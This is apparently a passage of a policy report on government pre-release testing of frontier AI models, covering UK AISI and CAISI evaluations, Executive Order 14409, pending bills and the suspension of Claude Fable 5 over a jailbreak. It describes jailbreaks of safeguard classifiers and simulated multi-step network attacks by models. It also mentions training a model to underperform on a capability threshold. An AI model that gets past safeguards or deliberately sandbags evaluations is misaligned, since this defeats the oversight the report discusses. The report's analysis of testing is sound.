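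UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some. The testers had unusually deep access. OpenAI gave them unpublished details of its safeguards, let them test with some protections switched off, and showed them the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. An outsider with only the public product would have had to work out much of this by trial and error.

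The test worked well because CAISI and OpenAI both wanted the fault fixed. No company wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts, and CAISI identified a specific fault that engineers could repair in a day. OpenAI itself published the description of the test, after it had made the repair. The test is therefore good evidence that government testers can find faults a capable company has missed, but weak evidence of what happens when a finding would prevent a launch.

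In the institutes' first joint test, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, American testers could get around the safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. They noted that other developers' models had the same weakness. Nobody in the industry knew how to fix it fully, so Anthropic had little reason to hold back one model because of it. The model was already on sale when the institutes published their report that November.

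### Claude Mythos Preview, tested twice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. UK AISI published its own test results later that month. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

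UK AISI also tested the model on a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

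With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore did not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

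In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The April version had failed that simulation.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The result on the industrial system is more informative, because a single success shows that a model can do the task. UK AISI therefore had to withdraw one of its more reassuring findings about the model a month after its first report. A pre-deployment test covers only the version the testers saw, so the clauses in these agreements that allow testing after release are at least as important as those that allow it before.

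The evaluations were valuable to the public because Anthropic's claim that its model was dangerously capable could also have served as advertising. UK AISI, a government body, ran its own tests and largely confirmed the claim. But this was an easy case, because the results agreed with what Anthropic had already announced and did not oblige it to do anything.

### A large institute and a small one

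CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, AP reports. The main differences are as follows:

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million, from AP's comparison |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to AP, with no permanent director in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
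| Publication | Guidance, and some model evaluations; reports on models stopped by August 2026 | Reports on named models, including Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 |
| Legal basis | No statute; access by agreement | No statute; access by agreement |
| Main aims | National security risks, voluntary standards, American competitiveness | Serious misuse, loss of control, the strength of safeguards |

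Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants specialists to join the government for limited "tours of duty". That may be the only realistic way to recruit them, but some testers would then expect to work later for the companies whose models they are testing.

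CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models much as before and to study whether people could lose control of them.

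In the United States the change of tone was sharper. In its June 2025 announcement, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The old institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so little changed in this respect. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who has led efforts to put CAISI into law, said in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

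CAISI's aims changed more than its daily work. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March gave it five areas of focus:

- supporting the spread of AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are about security, and the list omits harm to the public from a model that works as its developer intended. The full remit, however, includes both evaluating dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The government has thus given one small office the job of finding dangers in American models and defending their makers abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974,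 largely because people doubted that one agency could do both.

CAISI changed its name for the second time in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president directed federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new name had no obvious effect on the testing.

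### Whether a tester who needs permission can be independent

A developer can refuse access to a government institute that embarrasses it. An institute that depends on the developer's goodwill to test the next model may therefore soften its report on the current one, or agree not to publish it, even if nobody orders it to.

The institutes can reasonably reply that taxpayers fund them, so unlike a private auditor they do not lose income when a client leaves. CAISI describes its work as independent measurement. UK AISI has stressed that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so a company cannot use a favorable test as an official seal of approval. Some of the institutes' findings are also unflattering, including the dozen or more weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards and the publicly known tricks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies also depend on the institutes, whose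 skilled testers attack their products for free and, in the American case, offer access to knowledge that only the state has.

These points rebut the charge that the institutes do whatever developers want. But outsiders still can't tell whether developers can suppress the worst findings, because they see only the results that someone chose to publish. A published report that a developer had tried to stop would be better evidence of independence. In its access agreement with METR, Anthropic gave up any veto over findings on risks. NIST's announcements of the CAISI agreements include no such commitment.

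CAISI's published evaluations in 2026 include two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone could download these models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and risked no agreement by criticising them. Its silence on American models may reflect a wish to protect its agreements with their developers, but it may also have other causes, such as secrecy, lack of staff or orders from above.

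By August 2026, worried members of Congress had begun asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. In the autumn NIST listed new CAISI guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" goes slightly too far. But general guidance does not show whether a particular model is safe, which only a tester with access can know.

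In the United States, dependence on the White House may now be the bigger problem. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

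Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings for political reasons or to please the industry. Others think that officials closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because working near the president would help officials get a warning heard quickly but also make it easier for the president's staff to ask them to keep it private. Publication matters more under this arrangement than it did before, because it is the main way for outsiders to notice if a warning has been withheld.

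Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, asked in the AP story what role government testing plays if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One sensible division would be to leave most testing to outsiders with deep access, like METR, and have government testers handle only subjects that require secret knowledge. The accord does not set out such a division.

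### Bills to put CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has not formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A president or commerce secretary could therefore close it without a vote. Members of both parties have proposed bills to authorise it, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

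| Proposal | Stage reached | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senators introduced it in February 2026 | Put CAISI into law and expand hiring of technical experts |
| H.R. 9363 | House science committee approved it in June | Put CAISI into law, with $20 million a year |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in June | Put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years |
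| American AI Security Act | Representatives introduced it in November | Require reviews by the National Security Agency before release |

The Senate bill revives one that cleared a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. H.R. 9363 passed the House committee unanimously. Its sponsor, Obernolte, who also appears in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), thinks CAISI will eventually need nearly $100 million a year. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. At $20 million, CAISI would still have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

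A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. Obernolte's main argument for one is continuity, and he called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to build an agency from scratch. But a statute would not by itself give CAISI access to any model. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the centre would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines, so a developer could apparently still refuse it access.

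Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about the model's training and safety tests. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, though it could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. The government would therefore share in the decision to release a model as well as in testing it. But as an intelligence agency, the NSA is even less likely than CAISI to publish its findings.

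Trump's June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. His administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models but says the timing is uncertain under divided government. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

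Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to make government testing compulsory over the president's veto.

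## The federal pre-release review ordered in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary route for the American government to test models before release, alongside CAISI's agreements with five developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the new review, which applies only to models with advanced cyber abilities. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) calls the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach.

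### How a model comes under the review

The Federal Register published the full text of the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, they had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to these models.

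The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It is unclear from the wording whether the NSA director also rules on each model or other officials can apply the threshold. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, is only consulted, through NIST.

Cyber ability is the only criterion for review, so a model that could help someone culture a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

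A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come well after that, though summaries, including Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, often describe the period as 30 days before deployment. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

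Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These should, for example, stop an official from passing a training method to a rival company. But the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement or another law to get compensation for a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers.

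Under its final clause, the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still require a licence, and a later order might do so under another legal authority.

### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several prominent technology executives had also pushed back, and that Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

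The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The Miami Herald writes that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

Testers would find more in 90 days than in 30, but a developer might well have a better model by the time they finished. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. If the review was voluntary, a company that disliked a 90-day wait could have refused it or offered less time. So if the wait was among the executives' complaints, they may have expected the review to be hard to refuse.

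### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If it chose to take part, its path might look like this:

- **11 January:** The developer asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model.
- **25 January:** After classified tests, the government decides that it is.
- **1 February:** The developer gives the government access under a nondisclosure agreement. While officials test the model, they and the developer choose the trusted partners, perhaps a water utility and some community banks.
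- **3 March:** The 30 days end, and the partners receive the model. They use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar.
- **31 March:** The developer releases the model to the public.

The order limits only the period from 1 February to 3 March. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so that step could take two days or two months. It also doesn't explain how officials would measure a model's abilities before the period of access begins. The developer would presumably have to provide some access during this first step too, which could make the review longer than 30 days.

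If the testers discovered on 20 February that the model could take over a hospital's network, they could warn the developer, which could then add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead on 3 March as planned. The order gives officials no power to stop the release and doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the finding. For enforcement, it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but those prosecutions would come after the harm.

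According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the testers run out of time. A developer's refusal is the hardest of these to fix without a law. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to carry it out with their existing budgets.

### A framework the public has not seen

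The administration completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and showed it to companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. CBS News still described it as hidden in September. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, so the administration chose to keep the whole document private.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. There are practical reasons for this. Many of these models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and a small American laboratory might struggle with the paperwork. But testing before release is arguably most valuable for open models, because their developers cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. The review is voluntary, so including open models would not have forced any laboratory to take part.

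There are good reasons to keep some of the review secret. If a detailed threshold were published, a hostile government could learn which kinds of attack the NSA fears most, and developers might game the threshold. If a company knew that a model is covered once it solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, it could submit a version that solved 69, or train the model to do badly on such tasks.

Neither worry requires the government to hide everything. OpenAI publishes its Critical threshold as a general description of what a model can do, without the test questions, and the NSA could do the same. Keeping the framework from the public does little to prevent gaming, because the developers have the strongest motive to game the threshold and have seen the framework. The order also allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

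Without a published description, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is so high that almost no model reaches it, or whether officials treat similar models alike. A company that was not shown the framework can ask about its own model but cannot plan for the answer. If a developer announces that the government has reviewed its model, customers cannot judge what that means.

On 4 August, the day companies saw the framework, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" and case-by-case decisions about individual models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the five, argued in a statement that the administration's policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives". Opponents of regulation make the argument about China more often, but unpredictable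 rules can also make American models less attractive to foreign customers, who may fear losing access to them.

### Why a voluntary review may be hard to refuse

Some lawyers doubt that the review will stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is "voluntary in form" but has mandatory implications, and points to the measures the order sets up, including classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

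Procurement is one way such a review could become binding. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that hopes to sell to those agencies would find it awkward to refuse the NSA early access to its models. An agency could also buy only models that had been through the review. The threat of losing government business is credible, since the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026.

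Developers also have to consider what the government might do if they refuse. Ten days after the order, the administration used an export-control directive against two Anthropic models. A developer may decide that a month of testing is safer than an unexpected directive after release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how such actions affect compliance with the voluntary review.

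Informal pressure has drawbacks for both the government and companies. It works poorly on a developer that sells nothing to the government, and a new administration could drop it quickly. A company that gives in bears much of the burden of a legal rule without the published standard or right of appeal that a law would normally provide. Lawyers made these predictions in June, before the framework existed, by reasoning about incentives rather than observing how companies behaved.

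The voluntary review may also lead to a compulsory one. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the framework could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once the NSA has the tests and staff to examine models, a law requiring developers to submit them would be much easier to carry out.

### Two bills from Senator Warner

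Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed such a law in July. "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs," he said (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The stated purpose of his first bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was to improve the tracking of AI incidents and risks, but it also covered testing.

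Under that bill, developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the penalty for failing to comply as at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. The minimum for a full year would be $36.5 million, which a leading developer could probably afford.

The bill would not, however, require developers to get the government's approval before releasing a model. As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains, the NSA would share guidance with the developer, but the developer could ignore it. Warner compared compulsory testing to safety standards for drugs and cars, but a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug.

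In September Warner introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

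This would change four of the five jobs. The government would set standards for the companies' protocols, test every new frontier model and enforce the rules, and the law would require companies to report incidents.

### What one senator's objection stopped

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

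Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges", wanted federal standards to address the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. That warning has some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number. A new board with broad powers over a major industry should get at least a committee hearing, and Cruz could have arranged one as chairman.

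The objection doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who doubted that "we need to move", but agreeing to act is much easier than agreeing on a 45-day review. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, supports mandatory testing before release. Another, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, suggested starting with rules the industry thought it could work within, perhaps with some form of certification.

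Republicans have used the same procedure against each other. On 16 September, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a separate bill by John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A narrower definition of the models covered could have resolved the question, but unanimous consent leaves little room to negotiate one.

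Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test models. Companies could challenge in federal court a decision to block a release. Those talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

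### A developer's draft and a new Congress

On 1 October Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He argued in an interview for setting rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

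While Congress was away, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It confirmed this on 16 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and severe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department would first need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could halt a model on its own.

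The main proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Advise the developer |
| Warner's first bill, July | NSA, by law | At least 21 days before the model goes on the market | Advise, and fine a developer that withholds access |
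| Warner's second bill, September | AI Safety Board, by law | At least 45 days before release | Enforce technical standards |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, by law | Periodically | Ask a judge to suspend the model |

Requiring a judge's order would protect a developer from an arbitrary or political decision, and it resembles what Cruz said he wanted. But it could be slow when the danger is imminent, especially if the evidence is classified. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models harder to suspend, and its draft would replace some state laws that bind the company. But the draft would let the government block releases, which the June order does not. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

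Warner may have to reintroduce his bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a Senate majority and can replace Cruz as committee chairman. A single senator will still be able to block unanimous consent. Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so they may need up to four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required to end debate. Trump could also veto the bills. In September he said existing powers were already adequate to regulate technology companies.

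## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary review, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to apply export controls to two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

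### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, an upgrade of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills UK AISI had tested that spring. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, so preventing misuse depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

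The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who gets slightly past a classifier should still reach only harmless material.

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that probably no model can resist every jailbreak.

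The government had a chance to object before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and UK AISI helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

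Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials therefore already had a remedy in mind when news of a jailbreak arrived.

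### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

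Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. According to the Korean outlet Digital Today, Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours.

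David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's side says its executives argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The accounts agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when first asked, but differ on how much time and explanation it was given.

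The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### A licence for every foreign user

The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting the models anywhere or giving access to any "foreign person", "wherever located". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

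Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a rule for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

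Export law also applies inside the United States, where the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it. A Canadian engineer in Seattle, for example, could have used Fable 5 only under a licence. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Checking its direct customers would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into internal tools, which foreign employees can use. Anthropic might know that a customer is an American bank without knowing which employee typed a question.

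Mayer Brown considers several parts of the directive new:

- **The model as technology.** Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else. The letter did not identify what that something was.
- **Use as export.** A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill pending in Congress would extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it lacked that authority.
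- **A worldwide reach.** The department used a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

The law firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for the military-intelligence concern. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was harsher, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the legal authorities it cited were meant for publicly available AI systems.

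The procedure also had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

### How serious the jailbreak was

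The government's best argument is that Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to give the public without safeguards. If someone could get around those safeguards, the public might have Mythos 5. Sacks noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he argued that a way around a cyberweapon's safeguards is hard to call anything but serious. The same argument explains why officials did not act against other companies' models with similar weaknesses. An administration official told Axios that those models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

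Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing Amazon's report, the company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

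If those tests are right, the finding in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. The tests are Anthropic's own, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

The tests do not show whether there were other findings. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. If another company had found something worse, Anthropic's comparison would not cover it. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

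Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials did not raise this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. An export control makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well as a foreign one.

Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were CAISI's job. On 18 June, four House members from both parties had asked for the technical evaluation, the legal authority and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. Most people in Verasight's poll on the dispute gave no opinion,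 which was sensible given how little the government had disclosed.

### How the models came back

The shutdown disrupted work for people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Axios's *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* describes developers whose automated work froze mid-task and companies that switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

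Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington within days, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

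Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could vet each organisation that used it. Fable 5 would be available to anyone with an account, so its safeguards had to satisfy more people, and the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve its return.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That rate is little evidence of how the model would resist a different technique. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

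CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards too, it is hard to see what general standard Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. In that case, either the government wanted one particular weakness fixed, or its objection was not mainly about the strength of the safeguards.

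Anthropic also made several commitments:

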